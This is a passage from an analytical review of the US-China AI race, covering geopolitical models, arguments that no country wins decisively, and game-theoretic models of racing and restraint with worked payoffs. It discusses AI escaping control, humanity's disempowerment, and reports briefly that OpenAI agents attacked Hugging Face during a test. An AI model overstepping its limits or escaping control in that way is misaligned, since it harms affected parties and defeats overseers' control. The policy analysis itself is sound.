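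Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may have understated their case, though. Because of those dangers, they lower the payoff for a race between two countries, but they don't do the same for a country racing alone, which could also lose control of its AI. They also set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, a race between both countries might be worth less than 0, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. With the numbers they use, a country that was sure its rival would race should race too. But they take no view on what to do in that case, because they think that no rival is certain to race and that if one country holds back, the other is less likely to race.

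Their doubts that AI would give any country a decisive advantage weaken the argument of *The Manhattan Trap*. Without such an advantage, rivals have less reason to attack, and an AI that escaped control might not be able to overpower everyone. The two papers are best read as covering different cases. Pursuing a decisive advantage is very dangerous if AI can provide one, and coming second is bearable if it can't. But AI could also give a country a great deal of leverage without letting it dominate, at a risk its government considered tolerable. Many people who want America to stay ahead probably expect something like this, and neither paper really shows that they are wrong.

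### A model with three endings

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, describes what would happen if countries failed to agree on a way to prevent dangerous AI. The model begins when the feedback loop in AI research takes hold. From then on, each country's power depends only on how good its best AI is at improving AI. Superpowers expect this and invest heavily to be first.

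What happens next depends partly on whether the laggard can tell that it is losing. If it can, it will realise that its chance to stop the leader is running out. It is then likely to attack the leader's AI programme, which would start a highly destructive war. If nobody stops the leader, its AI eventually becomes powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage. Then either the leader keeps control of the AI and dominates the world permanently, or it loses control and humanity goes extinct or is permanently disempowered.

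Middle powers can do little to change this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or the equipment for making them, but in the model, superpowers build their own supply chains within a handful of years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would have trouble specifying which step in AI development would trigger such an extreme response. The remaining option, termed a "Vassal's Wager", is to back one superpower. This would work only if that superpower won, avoided a major war, kept control of its AI, and then chose to respect its ally's independence when nothing forced it to.

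A safe win would not obviously be bad for the winner. The model shows that every country loses only if it is combined with something like Katzke and Futerman's claim that the winner's own political system would suffer. The model also doesn't include how likely each ending is, so a reader who accepts all of it could still think a safe win probable enough to pursue.

The model has only three endings because its assumptions rule out the others.

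- **Countries reach no effective agreement.** This removes a negotiated halt, and the authors state it openly. It is also the assumption that some of them most want to make false: in the paper on the three doctrines, Amadori and colleagues urge governments to start coordinating before experts agree on whether superintelligence is near.
- **AI becomes good enough to automate AI research.** If progress stalls first, the authors offer no detailed forecast, though they warn of mass unemployment, manipulation on a huge scale and new weapons that could still undermine nuclear deterrence. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, include plateaus in capability among the paths they explore in five scenarios.
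- **The leader's advantage keeps growing.** If rivals could copy or steal its work quickly enough, several countries might reach superintelligence at about the same time.
- **A large enough lead defeats nuclear deterrence.** If it doesn't, the leader could finish first without dominating.
- **A laggard that attacks starts a major war.** This excludes sabotage that delays the leader without escalating, as well as threats that persuade both countries to stop.

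If any one of these assumptions failed, the race might end in continued rivalry or in a halt. The nuclear arms race is a precedent for continued rivalry. According to AI Frontiers, America was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. It never turned that monopoly into permanent dominance, and the Soviet Union caught up. The two countries then remained nuclear-armed rivals for decades without a nuclear war, although President Kennedy put the chance of one during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two.

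## The case that no country wins decisively

Many specialists on China and on technology expect the rivalry to continue, with neither a winner nor a catastrophe that ends it. They think a country gains power from AI by using it throughout its economy and armed forces. That takes years, so a single breakthrough or a short lead at the frontier would settle little.

### Kahl's uneven two-power world

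Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that neither the United States nor China can win decisively. He sees several contests at once: over the best models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology other countries adopt, and over building AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, by contrast, treated AI as a contest with one finish line.

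The United States leads in models and computing power. Kahl thinks its lead in models has narrowed, and that the best Chinese models are already nearly as good for everyday work such as translation or routine code. The gap in computing power is much wider. He estimates that the United States has roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent. These are loose estimates, since two months earlier, in the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), he said 75 and 15 percent.

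China's advantage is in manufacturing. Kahl says on the podcast that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000. Some Chinese factories run with the lights off because almost nobody works in them. He also expects China to do well in poorer countries, where its government will subsidise a package of adequate models, data centres, power supply and roads that American investors wouldn't find profitable. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly finds that China is concentrating on deployment, with cheap models that anyone can download, partly because American export controls have limited its other options.

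Kahl calls the likely result "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". America would sell most of the world's AI services and China would dominate AI in industry, much as America now dominates finance and China dominates manufacturing. He thinks President Trump made this more likely in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

The robot figures are weaker evidence than they look, because many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI. The figures mostly show that China has many factories where it could use AI. Kahl's forecast depends on China using AI in those factories, and on America not catching up in manufacturing with the help of its better models.

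### How a technology becomes national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a more general reason to doubt that the country that leads in AI models will win everything. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. He argues that a country rises by spreading such a technology through its economy faster than its rivals do, regardless of who invented it.

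One of his cases is how America overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century. The process began in the first half of the century, when engineers at American armouries wanted to make firearms with interchangeable parts, which required machine tools that could repeatedly cut metal to the same shape. Machinists who learned the work there took it to other companies, which soon used similar machines to make parts for sewing machines, then bicycles and eventually cars. Colleges trained more mechanical engineers, and manufacturers moved towards standard screw sizes, which made it easier to use one firm's parts with another's. American industry had become the most productive in the world by the early twentieth century, well over half a century after the process began.

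Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, so it should have done better than America if leading the newest industry mattered most. According to a *New Yorker* article quoted on the publisher's page for Ding's book, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. Ding makes a similar argument about the 1980s, when Japan dominated consumer electronics but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy.

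These are only a few cases, and they concern economic growth over decades. They are weaker evidence about military power, where a narrow invention can matter enormously. The atomic bomb, for example, changed world politics without widespread adoption in the economy.

Ding's theory also doesn't necessarily lead to Kahl's two-power world. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argues that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. If so, America would have the best models and faster adoption, and might end up far ahead. But its lead would grow slowly, giving China decades to respond. Kahl and Ding may be looking at different parts of the economy, since a country can be very good at putting robots into large factories and still be slow to get software into hospitals and small firms.

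### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. They are probably the best-known advocates of what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine.

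They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review of their work in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, uses legal research as an example. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Each stage has its own obstacles, and a better model doesn't remove a court's rules or a firm's liability for mistakes.

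Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They predict slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly, so the quality of a new model doesn't count for or against their prediction. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

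That example supports their case less than it seems to. The guide also reports that use of these models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use one. Apparently, having to choose from a menu had held people back, and OpenAI fixed that with one update. The guide's example of air traffic control is much stronger. The system still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though everyone can see the problems this causes, because institutions would have to change together to replace it.

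### Whether being first to AGI would be enough

Paul Triolo, who studies China's technology industry, argues more directly against the idea that the race has a finish line in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He thinks American policy rests on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, though supporters of this belief rarely say what that advantage would be. He says they also focus on what China might do with AGI and almost ignore how ordinary AI applications could help medicine or climate science.

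Triolo expects considerable uncertainty about when anyone has reached AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would necessarily know even after it had happened. The writer Dan Wang, in a passage that the Lowy Institute reproduces, likewise says there is "no race with a clear end point". Wang is sceptical that AI will give one country a decisive advantage, though he is not sceptical of AI in general.

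Even without a clear finish line, one country could still pull decisively ahead through a series of improvements, none of which looked like the arrival of AGI. Britain became the leading industrial power, although nobody can name the day it happened. Triolo's argument is a stronger objection to policies that treat a particular model or date as the moment of victory than to the idea that a country can win.

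It works best as a warning about mistaken beliefs. Triolo argues that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't have considered it. Like the accidental wars that Rendall and colleagues describe, such a conflict could happen even if AI never gave anyone a decisive advantage.

### Catastrophe without a deciding moment

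People who expect no decisive winner can still expect serious harm. Kahl includes a "race to the bottom" among the contests between America and China, and says they should avoid it. Terrorists could misuse AI, badly tested systems could fail in a power grid or an army, and a crisis could turn into a war. On this view, governments would face many smaller dangers over a long period and could learn from the early ones, so not everything would depend on the moment when somebody switches on the first superintelligence.

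Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to react quickly to harms that nobody can predict. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so societies have many opportunities to intervene after a model exists. They also think people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI can be controlled, the case against racing is much weaker, and so is the case for using a lead to gain time for safety work. A country could race, come first or second, and deal with problems as they appeared. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that their optimism about control is separate from their argument that adoption will be slow. An AI system could escape from a laboratory next year even if AI takes decades to change hospitals and farms.

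### If AI removes the bottlenecks

All these arguments rely on earlier technologies, none of which could carry out its own adoption. A machine tool couldn't train machinists, for example. AI might supply the missing skills, write the software that connects it to old systems, design factories and direct the robots that build them. If it also automated AI research, the systems doing this work would keep getting better. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026, predicts that each leading American laboratory will soon have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI systems working on better AI.

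A country with better AI could still finish a new weapon second if AI speeds up only the research. Suppose the weapon takes 10 years, 4 for research and 6 for building factories, testing and training crews. An American AI that made research ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 years. A Chinese AI half as good would make research five times faster, cutting it to 0.8 years. If China needed only 4.5 years for the rest, it would finish in 5.3 years, more than a year ahead of America. But if AI also made the remaining work ten times faster in both countries, America would finish first, in 1 year compared with China's 1.25.

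Kahl's two-power world depends on steps such as manufacturing staying slow. He points out that a country that designs a new missile still has to build it, but this argument is weaker if AI can do most of the building.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't overcome outside limits by improving its own design. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists some of these limits, including court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political opposition, and argues that people dismiss them too quickly by appealing to competitive pressure. There are also physical limits. Robots can't build more robots until there are enough of them to start with, and China has far more robots than any other country. Automating production might therefore help China before it helps the United States.

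The reply is fairly convincing for the civilian economy, but less so for a government that believes it is in a race for survival. Such a government can suspend regulations, seize land and order its own agencies to adopt a system. It wouldn't need law firms or hospitals to use AI if a few thousand officials and soldiers could get what they wanted from it. Armed forces have slow procedures too, as Kahl says of the Pentagon, and weapons still take time to build. But cyberattacks don't need a factory, and they seem the most likely way to turn a lead in models into power quickly.

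### What has happened since

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI developers were "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself, a claim that has held up poorly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, its AI, had written more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. This is the company's own figure, and writing code is only part of research. Anthropic still describes AI that fully builds its own successors as something that may come, and *Lossy self-improvement*, another essay from 2026, doubts that language models will keep accelerating progress on their own. But AI is clearly much closer to improving itself than it seemed a year earlier, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI gets there.

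An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 also weakened the case for optimism about control. It happened during a test, before any customer was involved, which counts against the claim that risks arise at deployment and suggests that control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. But the attack didn't end in catastrophe, and companies could learn from it, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to cope.

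Their central claim, that the wider economy will change slowly, has held up better so far. Anthropic's figure comes from a software company using its own product, which faces hardly any of the usual obstacles. A hospital or a car factory would be a much harder test. The leading American models have been ahead throughout, but neither country has turned better models into anything like control over the other.

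Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions matter to a race because a government with a large advantage in either skill could use it without building anything. The prediction about persuasion seems more doubtful, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots and a more persuasive model could reach them with the next update.

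## When two countries choose to race: a simple model

Whether a country benefits from racing depends partly on what its rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect each other's results, can show which combinations of decisions are likely to last. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither country would gain by changing its own choice alone. Both countries may still dislike a stable outcome, which is the usual worry about an AI race.

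### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents what seems to be the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's level of precaution is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

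A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's safe win depends on how hostile the teams are, ranging from 1 (as good as its own win) with no hostility to 0 (as bad as a disaster) with full hostility.

The danger depends heavily on how much skill matters. Teams drop all their precautions if skill hardly matters, but most stay careful if some teams are much better than others, because cutting corners then rarely changes who wins. The table uses the paper's formulas to show the chance of disaster in a case between these two, where the best possible team is ahead of the worst by as much as a team gains from dropping every precaution.

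| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half hostility | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, full hostility | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, half hostility | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, full hostility | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more hostility between teams always makes a disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

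Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead. Suppose two fully hostile teams know that one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a precaution level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The rival would then have almost a 20% chance of a safe win, which it prefers to losing. So the leader cuts its precautions to 0.3, where the rival can't overtake it even by taking no precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%. A close race is dangerous partly because both teams know the size of the gap.

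### The RAND model

A more recent model reduces the whole question to one choice for each country. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, give each country a baseline path and an accelerated path that puts less effort into reducing risk. The two countries choose at the same time, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. Four numbers determine what each country gets:

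- A is the value of building AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting AGI that the other country built.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline path beats an accelerating rival. It is below one half. If both countries choose the same path, each has a 50% chance of being first.
- c is a cost that both countries pay if either of them accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

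The simplest reading of c is the extra harm a country should expect from haste. For example, a 1% chance of a disaster that would do 200 units of harm makes c equal to 2.

Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. If both countries hold back, each expects half of 10 plus half of 4, which is 7. A country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of getting 10 and a 30% chance of getting 4, so it expects 8.2 minus c. A country that holds back alone expects 5.8 minus c. If both accelerate, each expects 7 minus c.

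| What happens | This country's payoff if c = 1 | This country's payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7 | 7 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| This country holds back alone | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 5 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 7.2 rather than 7 if the rival holds back, and 6 rather than 4.8 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 6, though each would have got 7 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a type of game that two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. In the story that goes with it, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if both kept quiet. Similarly, when both countries accelerate, each has the same 50% chance of winning as before but ends up 1 worse off.

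With c at 2, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, because its payoff is 7 rather than 6.2. It should still accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate, because its payoff is then 5 rather than 3.8. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable. This is a coordination game, the kind that *The Manhattan Trap* calls a trust dilemma.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller than the benefit of accelerating against a rival that holds back, and a coordination game if c is larger. That benefit is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to come second. Here it is 0.2 times 6, or 1.2.

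Many disagreements about AI races are disagreements about these numbers. Someone who expects AI to spread easily would put B close to A. If B were 8, the benefit of accelerating would fall to 0.4, and even a cost of 1 would be enough for a coordination game. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the loser would make B very low. If B were −20, the benefit would be 6, and a cost of 2 would no longer make restraint stable. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but the model also works with a negative B because the countries' choices depend only on the gap between A and B. They don't estimate any of the numbers, so we can't tell from the model which game America and China are playing.

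### Holding back alone

If the harm c is large, restraint is stable when both countries choose it, but a country has no reason to hold back once its rival is accelerating. The rival has already imposed c on both countries, and this country can't remove it. Accelerating still raises its chance of winning from 30% to 50%, a benefit of 1.2 however large c is. If c were 1,000, the country would get −993 by accelerating and −994.2 by holding back, so it would accelerate.

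*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model, again because every player suffers the same loss. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a country can benefit from holding back alone in models where the winner's own precautions determine the risk.

When c is larger, a country needs less trust in its rival to hold back. In the example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than 1.2 divided by c. This threshold is 60% when c is 2 and 12% when c is 10, and it never falls to zero.

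### A race that lasts for years

Because real governments can change course, Abraham and colleagues extend the model to a series of rounds. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives, which ends the game with the payoffs above. Otherwise, the countries earn interim returns from the less advanced AI they have built so far, and the game continues.

In the simpler version, each country picks one path at the start and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries expect to collect interim returns nine times before it arrives, compared with once if the chance is 50%.

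Abraham and colleagues say that a low chance of arrival makes cooperation easier, but that is true only if careful development has a higher payoff than racing until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 2, and a country gets 1 per round when both hold back and 1.5 when it accelerates alone. Accelerating alone lowers its payoff by 0.8 when AGI arrives but adds 0.5 in every round before that, so the country is ahead after two such rounds. Restraint is then stable only if AGI has more than about a 38% chance of arriving in each round. A government that thought AGI was far off might well race for the sake of better products and weapons before then.

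Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. Under a rule called a grim trigger, both hold back until one of them accelerates, and after that both accelerate for good. The country that cheats gets a head start for only one round, but it still pays c whenever AGI finally arrives. Cooperation lasts if

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. A country's interim return is C if both hold back, D if both accelerate and F if it accelerates alone.

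If the interim returns are all zero, this becomes c > (1 − p) × 1.2. When c is 1, two countries that choose only once will both race. With the grim trigger, the threat of retaliation alone can keep both from racing, as long as AGI has less than an 83% chance of arriving in the next round.

Interim returns can support restraint or undermine it. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, c is 1, C is 1 and F is 1.5. If D is 0.8, the left side of the condition is 2.8 and the right side is 0.75, so restraint lasts. If D is 1.2 because a race brings useful products sooner, the left side is −0.8 and the right side is 0.39, so restraint collapses. Restraint would then mean giving up those products for years. People who oppose a slowdown because it would delay cures and economic growth are in effect claiming that D exceeds C.

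The threat of retaliation also works only if there is likely to be a later round in which to retaliate. If both countries knew which round would be the last, each would accelerate in it. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, so they would never cooperate. Abraham and colleagues avoid this by keeping the chance of AGI the same in every round. In reality, that chance would probably rise as the technology improved, which would make restraint hardest to sustain when AGI looked imminent.

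A round is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the effect of longer delays by modeling two companies that can each stop for good, and they think the results may also apply to countries. If each company sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster is also a stable outcome. But finding out faster can occasionally backfire, because a company that expects to hear quickly may wait for its rival to stop first.

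This is broadly compatible with the finding that teams are safest when they know nothing. A team has a reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it can stop more safely if it learns that the rival has stopped.

Repetition doesn't help in every model. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a game in which America and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeating it makes their competition worse. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first also make it worse. Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes shared risks that build up over time.

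*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such games. Paired participants each chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but increased the player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

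The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players seemed to pay more attention to each other than to the maximum. In an analysis of 338 participants, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would develop unsafely in the next round, other things being equal. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was less robust.

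This fits the idea that restraint depends on what the other side does. But the researchers hadn't planned these analyses. Each player also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a disaster that harmed both sides. Governments may also behave quite differently from volunteers.

### If AGI is not certain

In the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI, so even two careful countries each have a 50% chance of coming second. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drops this assumption. If neither country builds superintelligence, both get a payoff of zero. If one builds it, that country either wins safely or causes a disaster for everyone. If both try, each has an even chance of building it first.

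This game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of disaster is low enough that a country would rather build alone than have neither country build. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance has to be below 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, it has to be below 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, below 1%. Above these levels, it is a coordination game.

The worse it would be to lose, the more a country must trust its rival before it holds back. These thresholds don't change, though, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't building anything. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster, and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do so. If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, the figure rises to 67%. Fear of a Chinese or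 American victory can therefore keep a race going even though both countries would prefer to stop.

The RAND model applies when countries choose between careful and hasty development, and AGI arrives either way. The post's model applies when they choose whether to build superintelligence at all, and it assumes that no third country or company would build it instead. A ban would therefore reduce the temptation to race more than a slowdown would, but only if it covered everyone who could build superintelligence.

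### If the two countries see different risks

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the costs and benefits the same way. This is a strong assumption, because even experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction.

Suppose America thinks c is 2 and China thinks it is 1. China will accelerate whatever America does. If America knows this, it will accelerate too, and will expect a payoff of 5 instead of the 7 it would expect from mutual restraint. One country's optimism is enough to start a race. America would still accelerate if its estimate of c were ten times higher, but mutual restraint would become stable if China's estimate rose above 1.2. A worried country would therefore gain more by convincing its rival of the danger than by studying the danger privately.

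Agreement about c might not prevent a race, because each government would also need to know that the other agreed. If both thought c was 2 but each believed the other thought it was 1, both would race. Public statements might not fix this, since a government could exaggerate its fears to get its rival to slow down.

### If two racers are more dangerous than one

The claim that a country never gains by holding back alone depends on the assumption that one accelerating country is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two might be more dangerous.

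Suppose a country that accelerates alone causes only half the harm that two accelerating countries cause. If the full harm is 4, a country whose rival accelerates gets 3.8 by holding back and 3 by accelerating. If its rival holds back, it gets 7 by holding back and 6.2 by accelerating. Each country does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so mutual restraint is the only stable outcome, and neither country needs to trust the other.

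But the same change makes a moderate danger harder to deal with. If the full harm is 2 and a lone accelerator causes only 1, accelerating alone gives a country 7.2, more than the 7 it gets from mutual restraint. A country facing an accelerating rival gets 5 by joining in and 4.8 by holding back. The coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma because a country that cheats now causes less harm. Whatever the other does, each country does better by restraint if the full harm is above 2.4 and by racing if it is below.

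The right assumption probably depends on the kind of danger. One country racing might be enough to provoke a war, and then the other's restraint wouldn't reduce the risk by much. Restraint would do more to prevent accidents, since two hurried projects give an AI two chances to escape.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that severe enough danger can rule out an all-out race. It models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of that research. The leader can make everyone safer by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up.

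In one example, safety research advances half as fast as a company at full speed. Danger is expressed as an effective rate of disaster, which averages out the rising risk of a continuing race. Below a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, the companies can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, an all-out race and a safe pace are both stable. Above 1, the all-out race is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a time even if its rival never did. Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range, because a company able to hide its best models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

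## Whether a worse catastrophe makes restraint more likely

Two recent preprints disagree about whether governments would be more careful with AI if they thought it could do more harm, although both assume rational, self-interested countries. Tan (2025) finds in *The Suicide Region* that countries race however large the catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe gives each country a selfish reason to halt. The two papers differ mainly over whether a country that holds back makes a disaster less likely.

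### A loss that cancels out

Tan, a finance researcher, finds it puzzling that America and China are speeding up, because standard investment theory advises waiting when an irreversible project is very uncertain.

In the model, two identical countries can each deploy AGI at any time. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI at that moment. It grows randomly, in the way that finance models often assume for share prices.
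- I is the leader's cost of deploying it.
- S is the follower's share of the value. Tan expects it to be close to 0.
- π is the chance that the AGI is safe. It equals 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast researchers learn.
- D is the harm that a disaster would do to each country.

The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected harm from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better once V is above the preemption threshold:

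V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

D does not appear in this formula. It does affect whether deploying is worthwhile at all. The leader's payoff is positive only if V is above the survival threshold:

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where each country would rather lead than follow even though leading has a negative expected value. The rate and volatility of V's growth don't affect either threshold.

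Tan assumes that S is about 0 but doesn't estimate the other quantities. For illustration, suppose I is 1, π is 0.5, S is 0 and V is currently 6.

| | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 2 | 2 |
| Survival threshold | 12 | 102 |
| Leader's payoff | −3 | −48 |
| Follower's payoff | −5 | −50 |

Making the disaster ten times worse widens the suicide region, but it doesn't give either country a reason to let the other go first, because leading is better than following by 2 in both columns.

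Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides against a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so its payoff from waiting is about 0 and the harm from a failed strike counts fully against striking. The threshold for a first strike therefore rises with D. In the AGI model, waiting does not protect a country from its rival's mistakes.

If fear of disaster can't stop the race, something else has to change the payoffs, and Tan proposes two ways to do it. The first is to make the leader post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. The collateral would have to be 2D to make the leader wait as long as is best for the two countries combined, because the disaster harms both. Tan concedes that no country could post twice the damage of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still help. The second is to share the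 prize. The follower's share would have to be at least (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D], which is 45% in the example when D is 10 and almost 50% when D is 100. A country that expected to win would have to promise its rival nearly half the prize, and the rival would have to believe the promise.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on the same model. It proposes a voluntary scheme that would make countries bear more of the cost of a disaster and would use the money it raised to speed up safety research. This research narrows the suicide region by raising π, but if the follower gets nothing, research alone closes the region only when the AGI is certain to be safe.

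### When the loss changes the choice

Roussel and colleagues have each country choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Their model also has five variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead in such things as computing power and research. It is 0 when the countries are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
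- The cost of lost control is C. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries get −C.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable country wins.
- The safety level, s, is the winner's chance of keeping control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races against a paused rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If two countries are evenly matched and only one races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%.

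A country should pause if C is above a threshold that depends on what its rival does. In the formulas below, q is the country's chance of losing if both countries make the same choice. Since q is 1 − P for the frontrunner and P for the laggard, the two formulas give four thresholds. The numbers are for W = 1, which makes coming second worth 0.

| Pause if C is at least | Either country, Δ = 0 | Frontrunner, Δ = 0.2 | Laggard, Δ = 0.2 |
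|---|---|---|---|
| When the rival pauses: qW(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| When the rival races: qsW(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

When countries are level, the payoffs favor restraint more as the catastrophe gets worse. At a C of 1, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At 5, it does better by copying its rival, and at 10, it does better by pausing, whatever its rival does.

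| Level countries, W = 1 | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This country races alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| This country pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. When the countries are evenly matched, Preemption lasts until C reaches about 1.6, and Safe Harmony begins at about 8.9. In the Trust range between those values, it is stable for both countries to pause and also for both to race, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

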